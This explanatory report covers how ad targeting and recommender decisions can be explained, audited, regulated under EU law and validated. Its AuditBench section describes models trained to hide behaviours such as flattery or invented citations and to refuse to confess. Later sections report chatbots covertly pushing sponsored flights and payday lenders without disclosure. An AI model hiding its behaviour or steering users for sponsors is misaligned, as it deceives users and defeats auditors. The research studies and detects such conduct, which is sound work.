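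Training models to write explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The written explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific changes that often did not matter. A user who asks why an ad appeared would get this kind of written answer.

### Agents that look for hidden behaviours

In the tests so far, someone had already chosen the behaviour to explain or the change to predict. An outside explainer may have to find out for itself what the target is doing. To test whether an explainer can do this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

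The researchers implanted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from thousands of chats that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 documents describing a fictional model that had it. The researchers also used two ways of training the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The table gives success rates across all 56 models, with 16 attempts per model.

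| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

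In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. The second tool makes the target write what a user might say next, which can reveal things it learned not to disclose as the assistant. The helper is another model that writes many different prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

The best tools were all black-box, but they need control over the chat format, which ordinary chatbot websites don't offer. Someone with only a chat window is closer to the 35.5% condition. Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier than explaining an ad, where a list of ten possible reasons would be little help to the user.

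Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. They did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training.

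Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can turn up the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it. First, agents often didn't use good tools. They never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, some tools distracted agents, as when models adjusted for honesty reported having faults they didn't have. Third, agents sometimes saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's reports on one model described how its enthusiasm grew during a conversation. This was the hidden behaviour, but agents mistook it for flattery.

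In the test closest to targeting, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the model itself wrote users' messages, with a helper model, it produced users who said they worked there. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An investigator can't make an ad system describe the users it treats differently, and so would have to guess which traits to vary.

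### How far the results apply to ad delivery

The laboratory results are a poor guide to how well an AI could explain ad targeting. An outside explainer built on a language model resembles other language models because they learned from similar text. It has much less in common with a ranking system trained on clicks and purchases, so its explanation, however plausible, is less likely to match how that system chooses ads.

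Experiments on ad systems are also far harder to run. Fifteen prompt edits with 30 responses each take 450 runs of the target model, which costs very little. An ad experiment on that scale would need hundreds of copies of one person's account, and the system would keep changing during the experiment.

Mayne and colleagues measured a limit on predicting language models that don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could score only 78%, because the rest was chance. Rival advertisers' bids set a similar limit on explaining ads, because they act like chance for any explainer that can't see them, however good it is.

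The scoring method also works for systems that target users, as long as a tester can change their inputs, and researchers could use it with ads they have bought themselves. But the scores that language models received for explaining one another don't show how well they would explain those systems.

### Hidden commercial steering in chatbots

Chatbots that recommend products are a much better fit because they are often the same models researchers test in the laboratory, and anyone can change one sentence of a question and ask again.

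Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether chatbots would put a sponsor ahead of the user. Most of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on twelve models, ten of them open. They told each model that it was a booking assistant for a website with three airline sponsors. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700.

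The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. In a second test, the user asked to book the cheaper airline. The open models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of trials, and did not make the sponsorship clear in 72% of those cases. As in the original study, the results depended on whether the user seemed rich or poor, so the steering was partly tailored to the user.

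Maier and colleagues report that when a user in financial trouble asked for help, 96% of the open models' replies promoted a payday lender. This figure may be too high, because they counted any reply that contained certain words, even if it advised against such loans. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but even if none of the 30 was wrong, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

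When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 1% of the time, and the two OpenAI models never did. A user could try the same thing with a real chatbot. If the recommendation changes, the user learns that it depended on how they asked, but not whether a sponsor was the reason. Someone would have to remove the sponsor from the chatbot's hidden instructions to establish that, and only the operator can do so.

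People are poor at noticing this kind of steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether anything had been promoted to them and, if so, named the books. The last column shows the average share of named books that were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

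| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Most people who were steered didn't suspect anything, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had pushed. An outside explainer could therefore help just by making people suspicious. Hiding the persuasion also made it less effective, which gives operators some reason not to hide it completely.

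Users also can't rely on a drop in answer quality to detect the ads. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether AI judges could detect steering from a single reply. They instructed small models to manipulate users in ten ways, including covertly promoting products, and mixed their replies with normal ones. Some judges received a description of the kind of manipulation to look for, while others looked for manipulation in general. The table gives the results for commercial manipulation.

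| Judge | Told what to look for: caught | Told what to look for: false alarms | Not told: caught | Not told: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 13% | 97% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 15% | 100% | 83% |
| o3 | 36% | 9% | 56% | 11% |

Half of the test replies were manipulative, which makes the judges look more useful than they would be if steering were rare. The share of alarms that are correct is

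precision = (caught × π) / (caught × π + false alarms × (1 − π))

where π is the share of replies that are manipulative. If 1% of replies contain hidden promotion, GPT-4.1's alarms would be right only 5% of the time, even when it knows what to look for. If a travel chatbot pushed its sponsors in 47% of replies, as the open models did in the flight experiment, the same judge would be right 82% of the time. A judge is therefore more useful for questions about purchases, where steering is likely, than as a constant monitor of every conversation.

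A newer judge, GPT-5.4, was not clearly better than GPT-4.1. Across all ten kinds of manipulation, when not told what to look for, it raised fewer false alarms but missed 27% of the manipulative replies, compared with 20% for GPT-4.1.

AI judges can also get a result badly wrong. When Maier and colleagues first ran their experiment, the judge could see the chatbot's private reasoning as well as its reply. The word "sponsor" appeared in that reasoning, so the judge counted the chatbot as having told the user about the sponsorship. As a result, concealment seemed to occur in 3% of cases, compared with about 96% in the original study.

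Even a correct alarm shows only that a reply favours a product. Srivastav and colleagues also looked for manipulation in publicly available models, and cited a small DeepSeek model's advice on two makes of car as an example of commercial manipulation. They present no evidence that a carmaker had paid for the advice, and the model could have learned the preference from its training text. An outside explainer that called the advice an ad might correctly identify the slant but misstate its cause.

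For now, the laboratory tests use sponsors written into a chatbot's instructions, so they involve no bids. That could change if chatbots adopt the kind of auction over an answer's wording that Google's researchers have explored. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) gives the example of someone asking how to learn an instrument online. The system combines a neutral reply with the replies preferred by a company that sells lessons and one that sells instruments. Asking again in different words might reveal that the answer favours the lessons, but not how much the other company had bid, so the answer would be as hard to explain fully as an ad on Instagram.

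## Legal disclosure and inside access

Outside tests cannot reveal a rival advertiser's bid or a chatbot's hidden instructions, but legislators, regulators and courts can make companies disclose them. The most detailed rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Articles 26 and 27 apply to online platforms except those run by small companies, while Articles 39 and 40 apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

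| Article | Who receives the information | What the platform must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | The person who sees an ad | A label marking it as an ad, the names of the advertiser and whoever paid, and the main parameters that determined who would see it |
| 27 | Anyone who reads the terms and conditions | The main parameters of the recommender system, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance |
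| 39 | Anyone | A searchable archive of ads, with the groups each ad was meant to reach or exclude and the number of people it reached |
| 40 | Regulators and approved researchers | Data for checking compliance or studying risks to society, and, for regulators, an explanation of how the algorithms work |

EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the DSA as in force, with a recent correction that does not affect the English text.

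Article 39 covers one of the omissions in Facebook's 2018 explanations by requiring the archive to include the main parameters used to exclude people. Article 27 is less useful to someone asking about a particular video, because a platform can comply by publishing one general description for all its users.

### Whether "main parameters" include the auction

Under Article 26, the platform must tell users the "main parameters used to determine the recipient" of an ad. That phrase could cover only the advertiser's choices, or delivery optimisation as well.

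The wording favours the broader reading. In the earlier example, advertiser B selected all adults in Germany, but the predicted response rates did much to determine which of them would see the ad. The DSA's introductory notes also say that the explanation should cover the logic used and, where applicable, the main profiling criteria. Article 39, by contrast, requires disclosure of which groups an ad was *intended* to reach, which points to the advertiser's choices. The legislators could have used the same wording in Article 26 if they had meant the same thing.

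Even on the broader reading, Article 26 requires little detail. It doesn't specify how to identify the main parameters, and a platform could argue that "your activity" is a parameter. It also concerns how the system chose an ad's recipient, not how it chose between ads. A platform could therefore explain why B's ad reached a particular person without mentioning that A's ad had competed for the slot and lost.

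### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to the personal data a company holds about them. This includes data the company generated itself, so a user can ask whether a platform has labelled them a "New mover". For some automated decisions, Article 15 also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The company said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". Unusually, she could see that the explanation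 did not fit the decision.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should give her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. As with the bouncer's false excuse, other people's results can show that the company did not follow the rule it disclosed.

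The EU court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. It must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must provide it even if the system is complex.

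The judges also suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This gives counterfactual explanations some legal support. But a counterfactual can leave out a factor that mattered, and a counterfactual about an ad also depends on what other advertisers bid.

The court did not require that the woman be able to check the explanation herself. If a company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The EU court rejected that rule because a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests case by case.

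Most ads probably fall outside this right to an explanation, which applies to fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. Under the European guidelines the court cited, typical targeted advertising doesn't meet that threshold, but some cases do, such as repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" for significant decisions, which leaves some room to argue that other decisions require it too.

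In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, one of which would let organizations refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. This could affect research on TikTok that relied on records obtained through access requests.

### Inferences from conversations

The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR. On 13 November 2026, the country's data protection regulator, the ICO, published *AdTech 3.0*, which considers how existing law applies when language models and AI agents help choose ads. *AdTech 3.0* concludes that these tools create no new data protection requirements, though companies may have to change how they meet existing ones. A company remains responsible for its use of personal information even if an AI agent runs the campaign.

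The ICO is particularly concerned about inferences. An advertising system might combine what someone types to a chatbot with their past behaviour to work out something they never disclosed and would not expect it to infer. The ICO expects companies to know what information enters such a system and which inferences, including those about sensitive matters such as health, influence the choice of ads. Companies also need evidence from their suppliers, because a label or a contractual promise is not enough.

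This is stricter than Article 26 in one respect, because a company that has to know which inferences affected its ads cannot use the complexity of its own system as an excuse. The expectation about what users should be told is weaker, since they need to understand how their prompts, earlier interactions or inferred interests "may affect" the ads they see. A general notice might satisfy that without identifying the inference behind any particular ad, much as Facebook's use of "may" did.

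Rijo (2026), in *Ad tech's most reliable numbers this week had to be pried out*, reports a September ruling by a German court in Cologne that what users type into Snapchat's chatbot is personal data, which cannot be used to steer ads without a legal basis. Even with this restriction, a user would have trouble telling whether an ad came from a conversation.

### Enforcement against X, TikTok and Meta

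The European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found three breaches. Two concerned the ad archive and researchers' access to public data, and the third concerned the blue checkmarks that X sells to subscribers. The decision did not address Article 26, so it left the meaning of "main parameters" open.

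*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes an ad archive that was of little use for studying targeting. Anyone searching it had to choose one advertiser, one country and a period. They could not search by an ad's content, who paid for it or its targeting parameters, so finding an unknown campaign was nearly impossible.

The archive was also slow by design. X's tool waited for the browser to check for updates 100 times, at two seconds each, before delivering a report, even an empty one. Looking up one advertiser in all 27 EU countries would therefore have taken 90 minutes. A French research institute searched the archive for ads shown to a sample of users and found only 58% of them, and the Commission's research supported this finding. The missing ads probably came from suspended or deleted accounts.

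X approved no applications from researchers before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of them. It rejected some researchers only because they were based outside the EU, although their projects were about risks within the EU.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix the archive and researcher access, according to its *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised better search, faster responses and free access to public data for eligible researchers. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X has six months to carry out the plan, so the results will not be known until 2027.

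TikTok avoided a fine over its ad archive by making binding commitments. It agreed to show ads in full, including their links, and to update the archive within 24 hours, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. TikTok had up to a year from December 2025 to implement the commitments.

Researchers can also apply for some non-public data under rules that took effect on 29 October 2025, as reported in Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*. In principle, this could include data about how an advertising system works and how the platform tests it. But the research must concern risks to society and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests, so a company that sold an AI explainer could not use this route to find out why its customers saw particular ads.

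The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act (DSA) has not made it clearer whether large platforms' measures prevent harm from their ad systems.

### What an inspector could test

The DSA lets the Commission inspect a company's premises, demand explanations of its algorithms and order access to its databases. With these powers, an inspector could run the experiment that outsiders can only approximate. Take the auction that B won by 0.25 euros to 0.20. An inspector could do the following:

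1. Obtain the log of the auction, with both bids, both predicted response rates, and any adjustments for quality or budget.
2. Check that the model and the user data match the ones the system used at that moment.
3. Remove one item from the user's history, such as a visit to a cycling website, and run the model again for both ads.
4. Recalculate the auction with the new predictions and everything else unchanged.

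If B's ad now loses, the inspector knows that the visit made the difference in this slot. None of the outside experiments described so far could establish that. If B still wins, perhaps because the visit had raised the predictions for both ads, the explanation "because you visited a cycling website" fails the test. The user would see the same ad and the same history in both cases.

Accurately replaying an ad decision depends on the platform having kept everything the decision used. Meta's systems change as they learn, and they adjust a campaign's value as its budget runs down, so a replay a month later could give a different answer if the old model or the adjustments are gone. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to keep information about ads for a year after they last appear, but it doesn't require them to keep auction logs.

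The published cases contain nothing like this experiment. According to Fabbri, the Commission built most of its case against X on evidence that researchers without confidential information could in principle have reproduced. He suggests that proving TikTok's feed addictive might take more than such evidence. In the TikTok case, the Commission did analyse the company's internal data and documents, according to a statement quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #7*.

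In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (November 2026), the European Commission announced a further finding that the feed has a harmful "rabbit hole" effect. Gong and colleagues had found no evidence of rabbit holes leading to extreme content about war or mental health. Both could be right, since they may have studied different topics or defined the effect differently. Outsiders will need to see the Commission's evidence to know whether the findings conflict.

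The latest case, announced on 3 December, is about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of these ads were seen billions of times in the EU, and that Meta did not adequately assess or reduce the risk. Meta can still contest this. The announcement does not explain how Meta's system chose who saw the scams.

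Court cases sometimes make internal records public. In September 2026, publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft refiled a brief with fewer redactions, which revealed that people using Microsoft's chatbot clicked through to some publishers' websites up to 94% less often than people using its ordinary search, as Rijo reports. Outsiders could not have measured this. But the figure does not show why the chatbot presented anything to users, and courts generally examine only the questions the parties raise.

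What regulators learn often stays secret too, so an inspection can establish why a user saw an ad without the user ever finding out. The public first saw the X decision when a US House committee released it in January 2026. The Commission published it in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). That month, the European Ombudsman also criticised the Commission for refusing to release a report on X's compliance, including parts that X had censored in its own version, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

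### X's published code

Publishing the code would let everyone inspect it, and X has done this for its main feed. In March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, the company released code that collected about 1,500 candidate posts, predicted how the user would react to each, and added up the predictions:

score = Σ (points for a reaction × predicted chance of that reaction)

Notes released with the code gave the points in use that April. A like added 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, while a report to the moderators subtracted 369. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. Post B has a 30% chance of a like but only a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1635. Post A ranks higher although the user is three times as likely to like post B. If the system also predicted a 0.05% chance that the user would report post A, that post's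 score would fall to almost zero.

This helps explain why one post outranks another, and a user could not have worked it out from a feed. The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for other people. An outside explainer that looked only at the user's interests would have missed this.

But Twitter didn't release the trained model that made the predictions, which had about 48 million weights, or the data used to train it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed this out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute soon after the release. Outsiders could see how Twitter combined predictions such as 10% and 1% into a score, but they couldn't calculate those predictions for a real user. Twitter also withheld the code that selected ads.

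Even the code that Twitter did publish was easy to misread. Readers found labels that marked whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said the labels were only for collecting statistics, and removed them. The labels showed that Twitter had tracked these authors' posts, but not that it had ranked them differently.

In January 2026 X published the code of a newer system. It predicts a user's reactions from their past behaviour, using a model based on Grok, the language model made by X's sister company xAI. According to the notes published with the code, X had removed all hand-designed features. The score is still a weighted sum, but this release did not include the weight for each reaction. The code reveals less than it did in 2023, because most of the decision now depends on the trained model, and the same code could run a model that favours sport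 or one that favours politics.

Publishing the code also does not prove that X runs that version. An inspector could compare it with the code on X's servers, or X could use the cryptographic proofs described earlier. Researchers could collect real feeds and look for results that the published code cannot produce. The Commission considered automated collection necessary for research into X's recommender, but X's terms banned it. X has promised to lift the ban for eligible researchers.

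### The case against fuller disclosure

Companies' main objection is that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Some of the information is valuable to competitors. If a platform told users that advertiser A had bid 10 euros, advertiser B could open an account and learn what its rival was willing to pay. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling offers a reasonable solution, in which the exact figures can go to a regulator while the user receives a shorter explanation. The user then has to trust the regulator, but that is better than having to trust the platform alone. Under the DSA, a platform may likewise ask to change a research request for non-public data that would expose trade secrets, but its commercial interests should not lead to an outright refusal.

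A second worry is that people would use the information to manipulate the system. Anyone who read Twitter's 2023 notes knew that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and so had a good reason to provoke replies with infuriating posts. This is a stronger argument against publishing a formula than against explaining one result. Telling a user that an ad depended on her visit to a cycling website gives a spammer little help, although someone who collected enough such explanations could begin to reconstruct the model. Vague explanations can also be exploited. In 2018 an advertiser could hide its use of a sensitive interest on Facebook by adding a more common one.

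Other users' privacy is harder to protect, because Meta's system learns from people who behave similarly. If an ad reached someone because a few others on a small uploaded contact list had responded to it, a complete explanation might reveal who they were or what they had bought. The platform could say that similar people's behaviour raised the prediction without identifying anyone. Checking that statement would still require the other people's records, so the EU court's solution applies here too. The platform would give the records to a regulator or judge, who would decide how much the user may see.

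## How to validate an outside explanation

A regulator with a platform's records could check an outside explainer's answers one at a time, but users and most developers will never see those records. Studies show that asking people or another AI whether an explanation seems good does not measure its faithfulness, although it is much easier.

### Ratings from people and AI judges

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) used a film recommender whose reasons they could see. It follows a path from a film the user has watched, through a shared feature, to a new film, such as from *Interstellar* through "Drama Film" to *Dark Water*. The researchers had a language model write explanations from 18 prompts. Some prompts included the path, while others included neither the path nor anything about the user's tastes, so the model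 made up a viewing history or a favourite genre.

Fourteen language models rated the explanations from all 18 prompts. The researchers also recruited 216 people, who each rated eight explanations from one of five prompts. All raters scored six statements from 1 to 5, including one about whether the explanation helped them understand why they saw the film. The table gives the average scores.

| What the writing model received | People | AI judges |
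|---|---|---|
| Nothing about tastes or the path; told to aim for transparency at a lay reader | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The user's past films; told to aim for transparency at a lay reader | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The user's past films; told to write for a lay reader | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The user's past films only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's actual path only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest scores to the invented reasons and the lowest to the true ones. The true explanations were also very short, at about 28 words, and longer explanations tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.46). The study therefore shows that an explanation can be false and still get good ratings, but it doesn't prove that people prefer false reasons.

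The raters also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement among people was between 0.04 and 0.11. The larger open models reached 0.21, and the other models were close to zero. Both people and models rated explanations as more transparent when the prompt had asked for transparency, although that instruction contained no information about the recommender.

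The judges were not the strongest models available in late 2026, but a stronger judge that read only the explanation would also have no evidence of what the recommender used.

Wardatzky and colleagues point out that their participants rated recommendations made for someone else, and might have spotted an invented history more easily if it had been their own. Manderlier and colleagues had people rate their own film recommendations. Their recommender describes each person as a mixture of five types, such as "The Thrill Seeker". One group received explanations based on those types, and another received explanations that cited films they had liked, which the recommender does not use directly. The second group reported a slightly better understanding of both why they got a film and how the system worked, even though the explanations they received were less faithful.

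Users may also rate an explanation highly because it is persuasive. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) ran an experiment with 759 Americans and found that explanations connecting a film to a person's viewing history met their needs better and made them more eager to watch it. A platform that kept whichever explanation users liked best could end up choosing the one that best promotes the film.

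### Comfort is a different measure

A true explanation can also make people uncomfortable. *Consumers, oblivious of being targeted, find online ads helpful* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment on *retargeting*, another name for remarketing, with 345 participants. They visited a mock shop that sold tote bags, then three other sites. Each group saw tote bag ads on none, one, two or all three of those sites. Half of each group also saw a label they could click for an explanation of why they were seeing the ads.

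Participants found persistent retargeting helpful, and it made them more willing to click, though the highest level also made them feel more watched. The explanatory label increased that feeling too, especially among people who had seen no tote bag ads and so had not been retargeted. Tutella does not give the size of these effects. An outside explainer that put a "why you were targeted" message beside every ad could also make people feel more watched, even when no product had followed them around.

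Two earlier studies found that people judge an explanation by how well it fits their view of themselves. In *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues (2018) interviewed 32 people from the San Francisco area. Twenty-two preferred explanations with specific information, such as a website they had visited. But 23 made up reasons for interests that Facebook had wrongly inferred about them. One man could not think why Facebook had listed Minneapolis, then suggested it was because he liked Prince, who came from there.

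Eslami and colleagues also had participants choose an audience for an ad and write the explanation. One man targeted young people who liked music, rented their homes and had a certain income. He chose to mention only age and music in his explanation because he didn't want an advertiser to repeat the other facts back to him.

In *Unpacking Perceptions of Data-Driven Inferences Underlying Online Targeting and Personalization*, Dolin, Weinshel and colleagues (2018) showed people a simulated ad with different explanations of why they were seeing it. Blase Ur, one of the researchers, said in a talk that people found an ad for dog beds better explained by their liking dogs than by their liking guitars, in that they rated the first explanation more informative. But an ad system might target guitarists because its data show that they buy dog beds, and the true explanation would then be rated less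 informative.

A second experiment asked 237 people about 160 of Google's roughly 2,000 advertising categories. According to Ur, people with more interest in a topic were ten times as likely to be more comfortable with personalisation based on it, and three times as likely to find it more useful. This finding is useful for designing a considerate explanation, but it is not evidence that the platform used the interest.

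### Planting reasons and placebos

A better test would start with planted ads, like those in the 2018 Facebook audit. The testers would recruit volunteers and, with their consent, collect the same feed and activity history that an outside explainer would use. The explainer would have to submit its answers before the testers revealed the campaign settings.

The ad's topic must not reveal the target audience. If all the bicycle ads are aimed at people interested in cycling, an explainer can get a perfect score by reading the ad and writing "you like cycling". The testers should therefore assign audiences at random, for example by aiming a third of the bicycle ads at people interested in cycling, a third at people interested in gardening, and a third at all adults in the country. An explainer that relies only on the topic would then be correct for a third of the campaigns.

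The ads for all adults are *placebo ads*, which the advertiser did not target at any particular interest. That is the correct answer even if the ad matches the user's hobbies. The platform's predictions may still affect which adults see the ad. The testers could reduce this effect, as the Facebook auditors tried to, but not remove it. Placebo ads can therefore expose false claims about the advertiser's targeting, but not about the platform's predictions.

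The test needs many placebos because false alarms can outnumber correct explanations. Suppose an explainer identifies the right interest for 80% of the ads that target one and names none for the other 20%, but also names an interest for 30% of placebo ads. If a fifth of the ads in a feed target an interest, 100 ads will produce 16 correct explanations and 24 false ones. Only 40% of the interests it names would be right, and a test without placebos would not reveal this.

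Testers should run the test twice, once with the platform's own explanation available to the explainer and once without. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the explainer inferred anything itself or just reworded the "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel.

Several volunteers may see the same campaign, so the number of campaigns matters more than the number of ad views. In the 2018 audit, 96 campaigns reached a volunteer, enough to measure an explainer's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. Measuring it to within 5 points would take about 385 campaigns. If campaigns reached volunteers as often as they did in 2018, the testers would have to buy about 540 for that many to reach a volunteer.

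### Scoring confidence and "cannot tell"

The explainer should state how likely each proposed cause is to be right. The testers can score this with the *Brier score*, which for one answer is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose an explainer is right 60% of the time. If it always states 90% confidence, its average score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it states 60%, its average is 0.24. Stating 50% every time would earn 0.25, so the overconfident explainer does worse than one that admits it has no idea.

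Users also need a plain answer, which should sometimes be "cannot tell". If a volunteer likes both cycling and gardening, the explainer has little basis for deciding which interest the bicycle ad targeted. If the testers gave no credit for an honest "cannot tell", the explainer's best strategy would be to guess.

The testers could award 1 point for a right answer, 0.8 for "cannot tell" and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 points on average, less than the 0.8 for abstaining, so the explainer should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. An explainer that never answered would average 0.8, so a useful one has to score higher than that. The testers should also publish the share of ads it explained, because even an accurate tool is not much use if it explains only 2% of a feed.

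How much credit an explanation deserves depends on the harm it would do if it were wrong. Wrongly telling a user that an advertiser was looking for cyclists is fairly harmless. Saying that it was looking for people in debt is more serious, so testers could reasonably demand 95% confidence for that claim.

### Predicting what will change

Planted ads cover only the campaigns the testers buy. To test explanations of the rest of the feed, the testers would need the explainer to predict what happens when a user behaves differently. It might predict that fishing ads will fall from 3% to 2% of a user's ad slots if the user stops watching fishing videos for two weeks. The testers would then randomly assign volunteers, or cloned accounts, to stop watching fishing videos or carry on as usual.

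The interventions should be *held out*, meaning the explainer's developers have not seen their results. Some should be actions whose effects are hard to guess from the ad's topic, such as changing the age on a profile or visiting an unrelated shop. Others should be actions that probably have no effect, because an explainer that always predicts a change will sometimes be right by luck.

The explainer must also beat a simple baseline that knows only the ad's topic. For a fishing ad, the baseline would predict that watching fishing videos raises the number of such ads by the average amount found in earlier tests, and that unrelated actions do nothing. The explainer's *skill* is

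skill = 1 − (explainer's average squared error / baseline's average squared error)

If the baseline's average squared error is 4 and the explainer's is 3, the skill score is 25%. A score of zero means the explainer adds nothing to what anyone could guess from the ad. This is the same idea as scoring a language model's explanations by how much they improve predictions of its behaviour, but with ads, testers have to wait days or weeks to find out what happened.

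### How many ads a test needs

Changes in a feed can be hard to distinguish from chance. To detect a change in an ad topic's share of slots from p₁ to p₂, the number of slots needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at 5% significance, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0291 = 0.0487, and the squared difference is 0.0001. With unrounded values for 1.96 and 0.84, n is 3,823, or about 3,800 independent slots in each condition.

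The 35 volunteers in the 2018 Facebook audit recorded about 750 ads each. Comparing two conditions would take about 7,600 ads, ten times as many. A heavy user would see that many ads sooner. About a quarter of the items in the TikTok feeds that Mosnar and colleagues studied were ads, so someone who scrolled past 200 items a day would see about 50 ads. The table shows how long a test on that person would take.

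| Change in the topic's share of slots | Slots in each condition | Days for both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 552 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 | 152 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 46 |
| 2% to 10% | 135 | 5 |

One person can detect a very strong effect within a week. The effects of single likes or page visits are probably much weaker, and during a five-month test the platform may change its system and the user may change their habits. Testing many possible causes requires even more data. With 20 possible causes and a standard correction for multiple tests, detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 7,300 slots in each condition.

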